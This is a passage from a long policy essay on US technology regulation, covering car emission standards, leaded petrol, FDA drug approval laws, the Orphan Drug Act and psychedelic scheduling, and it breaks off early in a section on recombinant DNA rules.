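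The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) by at least 90% from 1970 levels by the 1975 model year. Nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, had to fall by 90% by the 1976 model year. No car on sale came close to meeting these limits, so the standard was technology-forcing. Equitable Growth (2016) calls the act probably the most famous American example of such a standard. According to the website Resilience, Ford told Congress that it could not continue making cars after 1 January 1975 with the technology then available.

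| Pollutant (grams per mile) | New cars, about 1970 | 1970 act's target | Original deadline | Limit for 1981 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 4.1 | 0.41 | 1975 | 0.41 |
| Carbon monoxide | 34 | 3.4 | 1975 | 3.4 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 4.0 | 0.4 | 1976 | 1.0 |

The act let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the standards for one year if makers could not meet them. Five companies applied, including General Motors, Ford and Chrysler. EPA refused, but a federal appeals court sent the case back, and the agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, granted the extra year in EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973). He also set interim limits for 1975 that were looser than the act's but tight enough that most new cars needed a catalytic converter. After more delays, Congress rewrote the timetable in 1977 and loosened the limit on nitrogen oxides. Some makers got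 temporary exemptions on carbon monoxide, but new cars in general met the amended standards in 1981, six years late.

A catalytic converter passes exhaust through a honeycomb coated with metals such as platinum. The converters on 1975 cars helped carbon monoxide and unburned fuel combine with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. To clean up nitrogen oxides, a converter has to remove oxygen from them instead. A three-way converter does both jobs at once, but only if the engine burns about 14.7 kilograms of air for each kilogram of petrol. With more air, nitrogen oxides get through, and with less, carbon monoxide does. Makers therefore added an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a small computer that kept correcting the mixture. Volvo sold such a system in California from the 1977 model year, and by 1981 most new American cars had one.

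*Solutions That Reduce Pollution*, an EPA page archived in 2009, reports that cars by then emitted 75 to 90% less pollution per mile than their 1970 counterparts. Limits have tightened since, and new vehicles are now roughly 99% cleaner than 1970 models, according to EPA's *SmartWay Timeline*. Using half a century of data, the economists Mark Jacobsen, James Sallee, Joseph Shapiro and Arthur van Benthem concluded in 2023 that the standards caused most of the decline. They also found a weakness in exhaust standards, which apply only to new cars even though older cars produce most of the pollution. Safety rules also take time to reach most cars. Every new car in 2012 had electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, but only about a fifth of the cars on the road did.

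This rule worked partly because the chemistry of the converter was already known in 1970, whereas California's 1990 quota for electric cars had to wait some twenty years for a good battery. The converter also fitted onto an ordinary petrol car, so neither drivers nor factories had to change much. Engelhard, which made catalysts, and Corning, which made the ceramic, wanted to sell converters and so had reason to tell EPA more than the carmakers would. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how EPA used its hearings between 1972 and 1975 to find out what was technically possible.

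Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compare the exhaust limits with NHTSA's parallel attempt to force automatic crash protection, and argue that much depends on how officials carry out such a rule. NHTSA wanted automatic protection in new cars by 1973, so air bags arrived about a quarter of a century late. The exhaust limits had an advantage because Congress had written the 90% cut into the statute and let the EPA postpone it only briefly.

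### Unleaded petrol

Lead from petrol coats the metals in a catalytic converter and stops them working. From 1974, EPA therefore required filling stations to sell unleaded petrol for the new cars. It also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in ordinary petrol on health grounds, half a century after Yandell Henderson warned about gradual poisoning. Demand for leaded petrol fell as old cars were scrapped. From the start of 1986, EPA cut the permitted lead by about 90%, to 0.1 grams per gallon, and a ban for road vehicles followed in 1996.

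A federal health survey was taking blood samples while refiners cut the lead in petrol. Between 1976 and 1980 the average blood lead level in the United States fell from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, closely tracking the fall in refiners' use of lead. By 1988–91 it was 2.8. Among children aged one to five, the typical level was about 15 in the late 1970s and is now below 1. Petrol does not explain all of the fall, because food companies also stopped using lead solder in cans and builders stopped using lead paint, but the match in timing during the late 1970s is hard to explain any other way. The air in Los Angeles held 50 times as much lead in the 1970s as it does today, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*.

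### Repeal in 2025 and 2026

Limits on greenhouse gases from cars lasted a much shorter time. EPA decided in 2009 that these gases endanger public health, a finding it needed before it could regulate them, and the first limits applied to 2012 models. Later administrations loosened the limits, then tightened them twice, the second time in 2024. In February 2026, EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) withdrew the finding and repealed every greenhouse gas limit on vehicles.

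The fuel economy standards come from a separate law of 1975, so the administration could not simply abolish them. In 2025 Congress cut the fine for missing them to zero. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), signed on 25 September, loosened the standards for models up to 2031 and went back to amend those for 2022 to 2026. NHTSA now expects new cars and light trucks to average 34.9 miles per gallon in 2031, down from an earlier projection of 50.4, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026).

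The government says that the looser mileage rules will cut the average price of a new vehicle by $1,300 (Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026)). That figure doesn't include what the owner then spends on fuel. EPA also says the greenhouse gas repeal will save money, while Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that it will cost Americans more than $700 billion over 25 years.

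The older limits, which cover the pollutants that cause smog, are still in force, and no one influential proposes removing catalytic converters from cars. But EPA proposed in May 2026 to delay the next tightening from the 2027 to the 2029 model year, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

One reason for the difference is legal. Congress wrote the 1970 targets itself, whereas the greenhouse gas limits rested on a finding that a later administration could withdraw. The rules also differed in how much change they required. A converter changes one part of a petrol car, but EPA expected makers to meet the 2024 greenhouse gas limits largely by selling electric cars, which in its main projection would be more than half of new sales by 2032. Although the limits were written in fine-grained form, their effect had become coarse, and opponents attacked them as an electric vehicle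 mandate. The converter is also entrenched, because carmakers and their suppliers have built factories around it and other countries require it.

Twenty-four states and a dozen cities and counties asked a federal appeals court in March 2026 to overturn the greenhouse gas repeal, and the case was still pending on 19 November (Jones 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*). Courts have stopped a repeal before. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that NHTSA had not given adequate reasons for dropping the automatic crash protection rule in 1981, under the Reagan administration. The 2026 repeal may be harder to undo, because EPA now argues that the Clean Air Act never gave it power over pollutants without direct local or regional effects. If the courts agree, a future administration could not restore the limits without a new law from Congress.

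## Drugs: proof of safety and effect before sale

American carmakers certify their own cars, and the government looks for faults once the cars are on the road. A drug maker, however, has to persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Congress required honest labels in 1906, proof of safety in 1938 and proof of effect in 1962. Each time, reformers had been pushing bills for years, and Congress acted after a scandal or a disaster.

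### Honest labels

In nineteenth-century America a seller could put morphine in a baby's soothing syrup without listing it on the label. Members of Congress introduced nearly 100 food and drug bills from 1879 onwards, according to FDA's *Part I*, a chapter of the agency's official history. Congress passed one in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted readers with its account of the meat-packing industry.

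The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 required medicine makers to state on the label the amount of any of eleven dangerous ingredients, including alcohol, heroin and cocaine, but they did not have to test a medicine or ask permission to sell it. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the act covered only false statements about a medicine's identity, so false promises to cure remained legal. Congress responded in 1912 by banning "false and fraudulent" claims. Lehnhard (1973) explains in *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* that the word "and" required the government to prove that the seller intended to deceive. Banbar, a worthless diabetes remedy, stayed on sale for years after doctors had insulin.

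### Elixir Sulfanilamide

In 1933 Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced a bill to replace the 1906 act. To support reform, the FDA put together an exhibit of harmful products that were legal to sell, including a tonic containing radium and an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. Four years later, Congress still had not passed the bill.

Sulfanilamide was an early drug against streptococcal infections, and patients had used it safely as a tablet or powder. In 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison related to antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died of kidney failure, many of them children with sore throats. Medical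 journals had already reported that the solvent was toxic (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*), and a few animal tests would have shown it.

Selling an untested poison was not a crime, so the FDA could seize the stock only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not. Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles, and they recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons.

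Lawmakers then added a section on new drugs to the waiting bill, which became the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. The maker of a new drug had to send reports of safety tests to FDA. If FDA did not object within 60 days, which it could extend to 180, the maker could start selling. Drugs already on the market could stay on sale unless FDA proved they were dangerous, and no maker had to show that a drug worked.

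### Thalidomide

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on the drug industry in 1959. His main complaint was prices, and his bill would have made companies license their patents to rivals after three years. It also required proof that drugs worked. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on rare-disease drugs, notes that the original version lacked enough support in the Senate.

Meanwhile, doctors in Europe and elsewhere were giving pregnant women a sedative called thalidomide, which also relieved nausea. It caused birth defects, often severely shortened limbs, in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. In September 1960, an American company applied to the FDA to sell it. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was thin and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. She was still asking in November 1961, when the West German maker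 withdrew the drug.

Americans took thalidomide anyway, because the 1938 act did little to regulate drug trials. The company gave it to doctors for experimental use, and about 20,000 patients received it, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. In a 1962 survey, the FDA counted 3,879 women of childbearing age among the patients, and nine of these women had malformed babies.

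Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments in October 1962, after removing most of the price provisions. Makers now had to provide "substantial evidence" that a new drug worked, and FDA's failure to object no longer counted as approval. Thalidomide was an odd argument for requiring proof of effect, since it worked as a sedative and the 1938 safety rule had kept it off the American market. The new rules on trials addressed the actual failure. Companies had to submit animal results before testing a drug on people, and patients generally had to give informed consent. The disaster prompted Congress to act when it did, but much of the law came from Kefauver's draft.

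### How the approval gate works

The system that grew out of these laws has seven steps.

1. A company tests a compound in the laboratory and in animals, then sends FDA the results and a plan for human trials. It may begin after 30 days if FDA does not object and an independent ethics committee agrees.
2. In phase 1, between 20 and 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, take the drug. Researchers look for side effects and measure how the body handles each dose.
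3. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, to see whether it seems to work and at what dose.
4. In phase 3, typically 300 to 3,000 patients take part. Researchers assign them at random to the drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo, and where possible nobody involved knows who is getting which.
5. The company applies for approval. FDA's doctors, chemists and statisticians check the data, and inspectors may visit the factory. FDA aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application, or six if the drug promises a large improvement.
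6. FDA and the company settle the label, which sets out the approved uses, doses and warnings. The company may promote only the approved uses, though doctors may prescribe the drug for others.
7. After the launch the company must report side effects. FDA can add warnings, order more trials or withdraw approval.

Roughly one drug in ten that enters phase 1 reaches the market. For decades the FDA normally wanted two successful phase 3 trials, because a drug can pass one by luck. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of looking effective in a single trial. Out of 1,000 useless drugs, about 25 would pass one trial, and on average fewer than one would pass two independent trials.

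Even good trials miss rare harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. In a trial where 3,000 people take it, the chance of seeing at least one case is about 26%. If 2 million people take it after approval, about 200 will have liver failure.

Requiring proof before sale steers medicine as a whole in detail, because companies go on developing drugs and the law shapes how they test them. For each drug, the FDA's decision is a yes or no, though it can attach detailed conditions to a yes. When it approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, prescribers, pharmacies and patients had to register, and women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests. Requiring proof before sale also eases the dilemma of control, since companies have to find out a drug's main effects while it is still easy to stop.

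### Factories, trials and drugs already on sale

The 1962 law also let FDA set manufacturing standards and required it to inspect each factory at least once every two years. The biggest change in testing was what counted as evidence. Companies had often relied on letters from doctors who liked a product. In 1970 FDA defined what a well-controlled trial required, and in 1973 the Supreme Court upheld its authority to demand one.

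Congress applied the new standard to old drugs too. From 1966, expert panels reviewed more than 3,400 products that FDA had approved for safety alone between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 the agency had found about 2,225 of them effective for at least one use. The rest, about a third, either had failed to show that they worked for any use or were still under review. FDA gave these figures to Congress, and Karst (2016) reproduces them in *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*. The review affected more products than those the panels examined, because FDA estimated that five similar products were on sale for each one reviewed.

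The review also shows that it is much harder to remove a drug from sale than to refuse to approve one. Makers could ask for hearings and keep selling while they waited. Sixty-four years after the law, FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a decision from May 2026 on tablets combining oestrogen and androgen, and several cases that are still open.

FDA reviewed nonprescription medicines even more slowly. It began in 1972, when there were 200,000 to 300,000 such products. About ten years later, *FDA's Approach to Reviewing Over-the-Counter Drugs Is Reasonable, but Progress Is Slow*, by Congress's auditors at GAO, found final rules for only 4 of 64 categories. One panel judged the decongestant phenylephrine effective when taken by mouth, although only a few of fourteen studies had shown any benefit. In November 2024, FDA proposed removing it from cold remedies, according to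 Asimov Press' *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs*.

### Peltzman and the drug lag

In 1973 Sam Peltzman, whose work on car safety came two years later, published the best-known estimate of the 1962 law's costs. Companies introduced an average of about 42 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman assumed that companies develop drugs in response to demand, measured by factors such as the number of prescriptions. He estimated this relationship from data for 1948 to 1962, used it to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced after 1962 without the law, and attributed the difference between the predicted and actual numbers to the law. He concluded that the law explained "all of the observed difference".

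Peltzman also found that the law had not reduced the share of new drugs that were ineffective, and that less competition raised prices. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he estimated the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year, in sickness and death that the missing drugs would have prevented.

This method attributes everything that changed after 1962 to the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list other possible causes. Researchers may already have made the easy discoveries in the 1950s, and better toxicology made testing more expensive everywhere. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate hearing that the number of risky new drugs would have declined even if the FDA had done nothing.

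The number of new drugs was also falling in Britain, France and Germany. Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a comparison because it did not require proof of effect until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and about a third in Britain. If the British fall reflects every cause except the American law, the law roughly halved the number of new drugs per research dollar. Using fuller models, they estimated that the law raised the cost per new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, a little over a third of the total increase.

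That is a large effect, though far short of Peltzman's "all". The estimate may be too low, because British companies also sold drugs in America and Britain tightened its own safety checks in 1963. But the British figures before 1962 cover only two years, which is a weak base for comparison.

For new compounds, the evidence is mostly against FDA's initial argument that the missing drugs were unimportant. New compounds introduced in 1957–61 made up 20% of prescription drug sales at the end of that period, compared with 5.5% for those introduced in 1967–71. Fewer than a tenth of new compounds were ineffective by Peltzman's expert ratings, both before and after 1962. FDA's review of old products found many more failures, probably because it included mixtures and variants of existing ingredients. Introductions of such products fell from about 298 a year to 94, and the loss of the useless ones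 did not harm patients.

Critics called the delay in getting new medicines to Americans the "drug lag". FDA's average approval time rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. Heart drugs called beta blockers reached American patients years after British ones, and later trials showed that they prevent deaths after a heart attack. But practolol, a beta blocker that critics wanted FDA to approve, damaged the eyes and scarred the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it in Britain in the mid-1970s. The lag prevented some deaths but probably caused more.

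Testing now costs far more. Estimates of the average cost of developing a drug, including the cost of failed drugs, range from about $1 billion to $2.6 billion. The law is responsible for only part of this cost, because doctors and insurers would want trials even if the law didn't require them.

### AIDS and accelerated approval

Patients became the most effective critics of requiring proof before sale in the 1980s, when AIDS killed nearly everyone who developed it. The FDA quickly approved AZT, the first drug against the virus. Researchers stopped a trial of 282 patients in 1986 because 19 people on the placebo had died, compared with one on AZT, and approval followed in March 1987.

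Other drugs took longer to arrive, and in October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters. They wanted quicker approval and access to unapproved drugs for people too ill to wait. Some of them studied the science closely enough to win seats on the committees that planned trials.

In 1992 the FDA created *accelerated approval* for drugs against serious illnesses. Normally a company has to show that patients live longer or feel better, which can take years. Accelerated approval lets it show an effect on a stand-in measure, such as a patient's count of the immune cells that HIV destroys, if that measure is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. In 1996 the FDA took 42 days to approve indinavir, one of the drugs that made combination treatment for HIV work. American AIDS deaths fell by nearly half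 the following year.

A stand-in measure can mislead, however. The Concorde trial found in 1993 that giving AZT to people before they had symptoms raised their immune cell counts without helping them live longer. In 2021, FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because it cleared protein deposits from the brain, although ten of the agency's eleven outside advisers had voted that the evidence did not show a benefit to patients. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, largely refused to pay for the drug, and its maker discontinued it in 2024.

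Congress responded in 2022 by letting FDA require that the confirming trial be under way before approval. Herder (2023) interviewed senior FDA officials for *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* and thinks the problem goes beyond one drug and that the agency needs structural reform. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, finds that more than one in ten new drugs since 1992 have used accelerated approval.

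### Industry fees

In 1992 Congress tried to speed up reviews by letting FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return FDA agreed to meet deadlines. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026, and fees now pay for most of the drug review programme.

Federal auditors found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons was 3.1% before the fees and 3.5% after. Withdrawals are so rare that a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

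Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most 56,000 years had been lost, assuming the fees were responsible for all the harm from drugs that were later withdrawn. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues found that drugs FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times more likely than others to be withdrawn for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data. Both findings could be right, since reviewers can save lives by working faster on average and still make mistakes when they are rushed.

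FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and about 20 million Americans took it before a trial showed in 2004 that it raised the risk of heart attacks. When Congress renewed the fees in 2007, it gave FDA the power to order safety trials and label changes after approval.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The government announced in March 2025 that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. That June the agency offered some companies vouchers for a one- to two-month review of drugs that served national priorities. In February 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and a senior official, Vinay Prasad, announced that one main trial plus supporting evidence would be the default for approval.

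Practice had been moving that way for years. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed every new drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one. A single large trial with a clear result can be more convincing than two small ones. With a borderline result, though, the 2.5% chance of a false success matters, and so does how strictly FDA judges the supporting evidence.

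The agency was still short of staff in November 2026, with more than 1,000 vacancies (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Some analysts expect it to have no permanent head before President Trump's term ends, according to a 1 December report (Gardner 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). The 1962 requirement of substantial evidence is still law, but officials have wide discretion over what satisfies it.

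## Drugs: choosing which medicines get developed

The 1962 law regulated how companies tested medicines but not which ones they worked on. Two other American laws steered that choice coarsely. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 encouraged work on rare diseases by subsidising drugs for them. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 discouraged work on LSD and other psychedelics by putting them under the strictest legal controls.

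### Paying for rare-disease drugs

A trial costs about as much for a rare disease as for a common one, but far fewer patients will buy the drug. By the early 1980s companies had shelved some promising drugs, known as "orphan" drugs, for this reason or because they could not patent them. A congressional survey found that companies had brought only 10 drugs for rare diseases to market in the previous decade, and patients' groups lobbied for a law.

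The act offers two main incentives. The first is seven years of exclusive sale after approval, during which the FDA may not approve another company's version of the same drug for the same rare disease. This is narrower than a patent, so it matters most when a drug's patents are weak or about to expire. The second is a tax credit that originally covered half the cost of human trials. Congress cut it to a quarter in 2017.

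Suppose a company expects a drug to earn $30 million after manufacturing costs, and the trials will cost $40 million. It would lose $10 million, so it drops the drug. A 50% credit on trial costs returns $20 million and turns the loss into a $10 million profit. The same credit would leave a drug that earns only $10 million unprofitable, and it would give $20 million to the maker of a drug that earns $100 million and would have been developed anyway.

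At first a company had to show that it did not expect to recover its costs from American sales. That was hard to prove, and few companies responded. In 1984 Congress changed the rule so that a disease qualifies if fewer than 200,000 Americans have it. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) cites a government inspector's finding that this figure was arbitrary and came from estimates for narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis.

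### How much the act achieved

The FDA approved 274 orphan drugs between 2006 and 2015, compared with 10 in the decade before the Orphan Drug Act. By the end of 2022 it had approved drugs for 392 rare diseases under the programme (Fermaglich and Miller, 2023, *A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions*). There are thousands of rare diseases, so most still have no such drug.

Drug research as a whole grew over those decades, so not all of the increase was due to the act. To separate the act's effect from this general growth, Yin (2006), in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?*, compared 1,023 rare diseases with 148 uncommon diseases that had too many patients to qualify for the subsidy. He took all of them from a patients' organisation's list, so that companies could not have invented any of them to get the subsidy, and counted the new trials for each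 disease from 1981 to 1994.

Companies started about 11 trials a year for the rare diseases in 1981–83 and about 72 a year in 1984–94, a 6.4-fold rise. For the comparison diseases, the number rose 3.6-fold, from about 19 a year to about 70. Yin attributes the difference between the two rises to the act. Using a statistical model, he estimates that companies started 68% more trials for rare diseases than they would have without it.

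Yin had only three years of data from before the change, and rare-disease trials were already growing faster than the others in those years, so some of the extra growth might have happened anyway. But Yin also looked at six diseases, including AIDS, that outgrew the 200,000 limit and lost the subsidy. New trials for them fell by about 30% relative to similar diseases, which is hard to explain unless the subsidy mattered.

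The effect was strongest in the first three years, probably because companies were finishing drugs they had shelved. The published version of the study, *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008), reports a lasting increase only for the more common of the rare diseases. A tax credit lowers a company's costs but does not raise its revenue, so it does least for diseases with very few patients.

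*The economics of pharmaceutical development* (Matheny, 2013) finds no significant jump in prescriptions at the 200,000 line and suggests that the incentives may have raised prices. The lack of a jump is evidence against a large benefit to patients. However, more trials need not lead to more prescriptions, and companies with a drug for a disease just over the line also had a way to get the subsidy.

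### High prices, split diseases and unneeded subsidies

Companies could get round the limit on prevalence by dividing a common disease into rare ones. Parkinson's disease is too common to qualify, but the FDA gave orphan status to a treatment called Spheramine for its late stages. Doctors can prescribe a drug for uses not on its label, so a company can collect the subsidy for the small group of patients and also sell to the large one. When the six diseases Yin studied lost their orphan status, trials for qualifying subdivisions of them nearly quadrupled.

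Yin estimates that about a quarter of the trials the act generated were of this kind. Some subdivisions are medically real. A drug for one genetic type of cancer, for example, may do nothing for other patients. Yin tried to separate these subdivisions out. The European Union is stricter about subgroups that companies define by a biological marker. Martin and colleagues, in *Discordance in orphan drug approvals*, found that only 29% of the FDA's 814 orphan approvals between 2011 and 2023 also had orphan status in Europe. European regulators approved another 38% as ordinary medicines.

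The act puts no limit on prices. In 2015 the median orphan drug cost nearly $100,000 a year, almost 20 times the median for other drugs. Insurers usually pay, because there is often no other treatment and each drug has few users. In one large insurer's records, orphan drugs rose from 7.3% of spending on brand-name drugs in 1995–2005 to 20.6% in 2006–16.

These prices also weaken the case for the subsidy. Kalydeco treats the 4 to 5% of cystic fibrosis patients who have a particular mutation, yet its maker reported $700 million in revenue from it in 2016. A company that expects sales like that doesn't need a tax credit. The credits cost the Treasury an estimated $2.3 billion in 2017. *The US Orphan Drug Act*, a review of the programme's record, found that at least 9% of orphan drugs had become blockbusters, and that companies had brought back at least 14 discontinued products as orphan drugs.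 Bagley and colleagues accept that there would be fewer orphan drugs without the act, but nobody has a good estimate of how many fewer at today's prices.

### LSD research and its decline

LSD reached American psychiatrists in 1949 from the Swiss company Sandoz. Some gave patients small doses to help them talk in psychotherapy. Others gave a single large dose, with therapy before and after it, hoping that an overwhelming experience would make an alcoholic stop drinking. Canadian researchers reported that half of their chronic alcoholics improved. By 1963 Sandoz could give the FDA a list of more than 1,000 scientific papers, and the agency's medical staff noted no deaths or serious side effects in them.

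The 1962 rules on human trials covered individual doctors as well as companies, and they required data on how a drug was made. *Prohibited or regulated?* (Oram, 2016) describes how this affected Harold Abramson, a New York psychiatrist who had worked with LSD since 1951 and still had a stock of it. Only Sandoz had the manufacturing data, which it had given to the FDA in confidence, and it refused to let Abramson use them. The FDA ended his application in 1965, and he never gave LSD to patients again.

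Sandoz itself supplied about 70 projects, all in hospitals and backed by the government. By then LSD had become a street drug, and a 1965 law banned making or selling it outside approved research. In April 1966 Sandoz withdrew, citing the publicity and the black market. Its patent had also expired. The number of projects fell to nine. The FDA and two other federal agencies kept the remaining work going, and the National Institute of Mental Health took over Sandoz's stock.

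The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorted drugs into five schedules and put LSD, psilocybin (the active ingredient of "magic mushrooms") and mescaline in Schedule I, the strictest. A Schedule I drug has a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use in the United States, and no accepted safety under medical supervision. In practice, officials took the last two criteria to mean that the FDA had not approved the drug. Amphetamine was also widely abused, but doctors were already prescribing it legally, so it went into a lower schedule.

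The act allowed research, but a researcher needed a registration from the Attorney General as well as the FDA's agreement. The Attorney General had to ask the health department about the researcher and the plan. If the department was in favour, he could refuse only for a false application, a drug felony or a lost medical licence. Even so, federal mental health funding for psychedelic studies stopped in 1974, and the last study ended in 1976.

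### Whether the 1970 law or the trial rules ended the research

The 1970 law cannot explain the fall from 70 projects to nine, which happened four years earlier. In *Efficacy and Enlightenment* (2012), Oram mostly blames the 1962 rules, arguing that LSD therapy fitted badly with the trials the FDA now wanted. Patients and doctors could easily tell a large dose of LSD from a placebo. The treatment also depended on the therapist and the setting, which a trial is supposed to hold constant.

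The treatment may have worked less well than its supporters thought. A review published in September 2026, *Psychedelic therapy without durable effects*, re-examined the controlled studies from 1965 to 1977 and found no lasting benefit. The enthusiastic reports of the 1950s came from studies without control groups. Bonson (2017), in *Regulation of human research with LSD in the United States (1949-1987)*, reports that many investigators fell short of both scientific standards and federal requirements. Disappointing results would have discouraged researchers and funders whatever the drug laws were.

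The 1970 law probably did more to stop the research from restarting. In a 1972 survey of people interested in psychedelics, 81% called red tape a large obstacle, though such people were likely to think so. FDA officials replied that they received few applications, and that marijuana researchers coped with the same rules. But human studies did not resume until around 1990, when Rick Strassman of the University of New Mexico got permission to give volunteers the psychedelic DMT. He wrote in *Human hallucinogenic drug research in the United States* (1991) that "daunting regulatory hurdles" had put other investigators off.

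### MDMA and psilocybin

The first of the revived treatments to reach the FDA used MDMA, known as ecstasy, which the government had put in Schedule I in 1985. Lykos Therapeutics tested it with psychotherapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. By the end of its second phase 3 trial, 71% of the people who took MDMA no longer met the criteria for the disorder, compared with 48% of those who had the same therapy with a placebo.

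But most participants could tell which they had taken, so hope and disappointment may have caused part of the difference. In June 2024 the FDA's outside advisers voted nine to two that the evidence did not show the treatment worked. They also worried about gaps in the safety records and a therapist's misconduct in an earlier trial. That August the FDA refused approval and asked for another phase 3 trial.

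Psilocybin is now the closest to approval. Compass Pathways, a British company, has tested a synthetic version on people whose depression had not responded to other drugs. In its first phase 3 trial, one dose lowered scores on a 60-point depression scale by 3.6 points more than a placebo did. That is a modest effect, though these patients are hard to treat. Its second trial, with nearly 600 people, gave one group a token dose of 1 milligram so that everybody knew they were taking some psilocybin. The company reported that the benefit lasted six months (Pinching, 2026, *Compass Pathways reports six‑month data confirming durable profile of COMP360*).

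Compass completed its application to the FDA on 9 November 2026 (Kuntz, *NDA Submission Complete*, 2026). The non-profit Usona Institute is competing with Compass for the first approval, and Parrish (*Will the first approved psychedelic become a blockbuster?*, 2026) thinks price and insurance cover could decide which of them sells more. The FDA has reportedly shelved its fast-review vouchers, so both may have to wait for a standard review (Psychiatric Times, *Looking Forward At COMP360 Psilocybin*, 2026). The FDA had approved neither organisation's drug by early December.

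If the FDA approves a psilocybin drug, a 2015 law gives the Drug Enforcement Administration about 90 days to move that product to a lower schedule. Mushrooms that contain psilocybin could stay in Schedule I.

### Aim and reversal

The Orphan Drug Act was meant for drugs that companies would not otherwise develop. The 1983 test, based on expected losses, fitted that aim, but companies could hardly use it. The 1984 test, based on the number of patients, was easy to use but fitted the aim less well. Profitable drugs and drugs for subsets of common diseases qualified, while the rarest diseases gained least. Still, by Yin's figures, about three-quarters of the extra trials were for genuinely rare diseases or real subgroups, so the subsidy was reasonably well targeted.

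The Controlled Substances Act was aimed at recreational drug use, but it worked poorly against LSD. In the University of Michigan's yearly survey, the share of final-year high school students who had taken LSD in the previous year was about 7% in 1975 and nearly 9% in 1996. Medical research with LSD had stopped in the meantime, although Congress had made an exception for it.

Congress can change the subsidy whenever it passes a tax law, as it did in 2017, and drugs already on sale stay on sale. Changing it is politically difficult because companies and patients' groups both defend the subsidy. In July 2025 Congress exempted more orphan drugs from Medicare price negotiation, at an estimated cost of $8.8 billion, according to KFF's *People with Medicare Will Face Higher Costs for Some Orphan Drugs*.

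Officials can take a drug out of Schedule I by rule, without a vote in Congress. But they need proof of medical use, which in practice has meant FDA approval. That requires large trials, which no company wanted to pay for once the patents had expired. In Collingridge's terms, the decision was hard to correct, because the scheduling discouraged the research that could have shown whether it was a mistake. Compass filed its application 56 years after Congress put psilocybin in Schedule I.

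## Genetic engineering: laboratory rules for recombinant DNA

In 1974, biologists working with recombinant DNA put off some of their own experiments. Seven months later they agreed to go ahead with most of them under detailed safety rules, so the halt was much shorter than the one in psychedelic research.

### What biologists feared

To join DNA from different organisms, biologists use plasmids, small loops of DNA that many bacteria carry in addition to their main chromosome. A researcher takes out a plasmid, cuts it open with an enzyme and mixes it with DNA from, say, a frog. Some of the loops close up with a piece of frog DNA inside. The researcher puts them back into bacteria, which copy the frog DNA every time they divide. Talbot points out in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the added DNA is less than a thousandth of the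 total, so the result is not half frog. But a flask of such bacteria can produce large amounts of a single gene, and sometimes of the protein it codes for.

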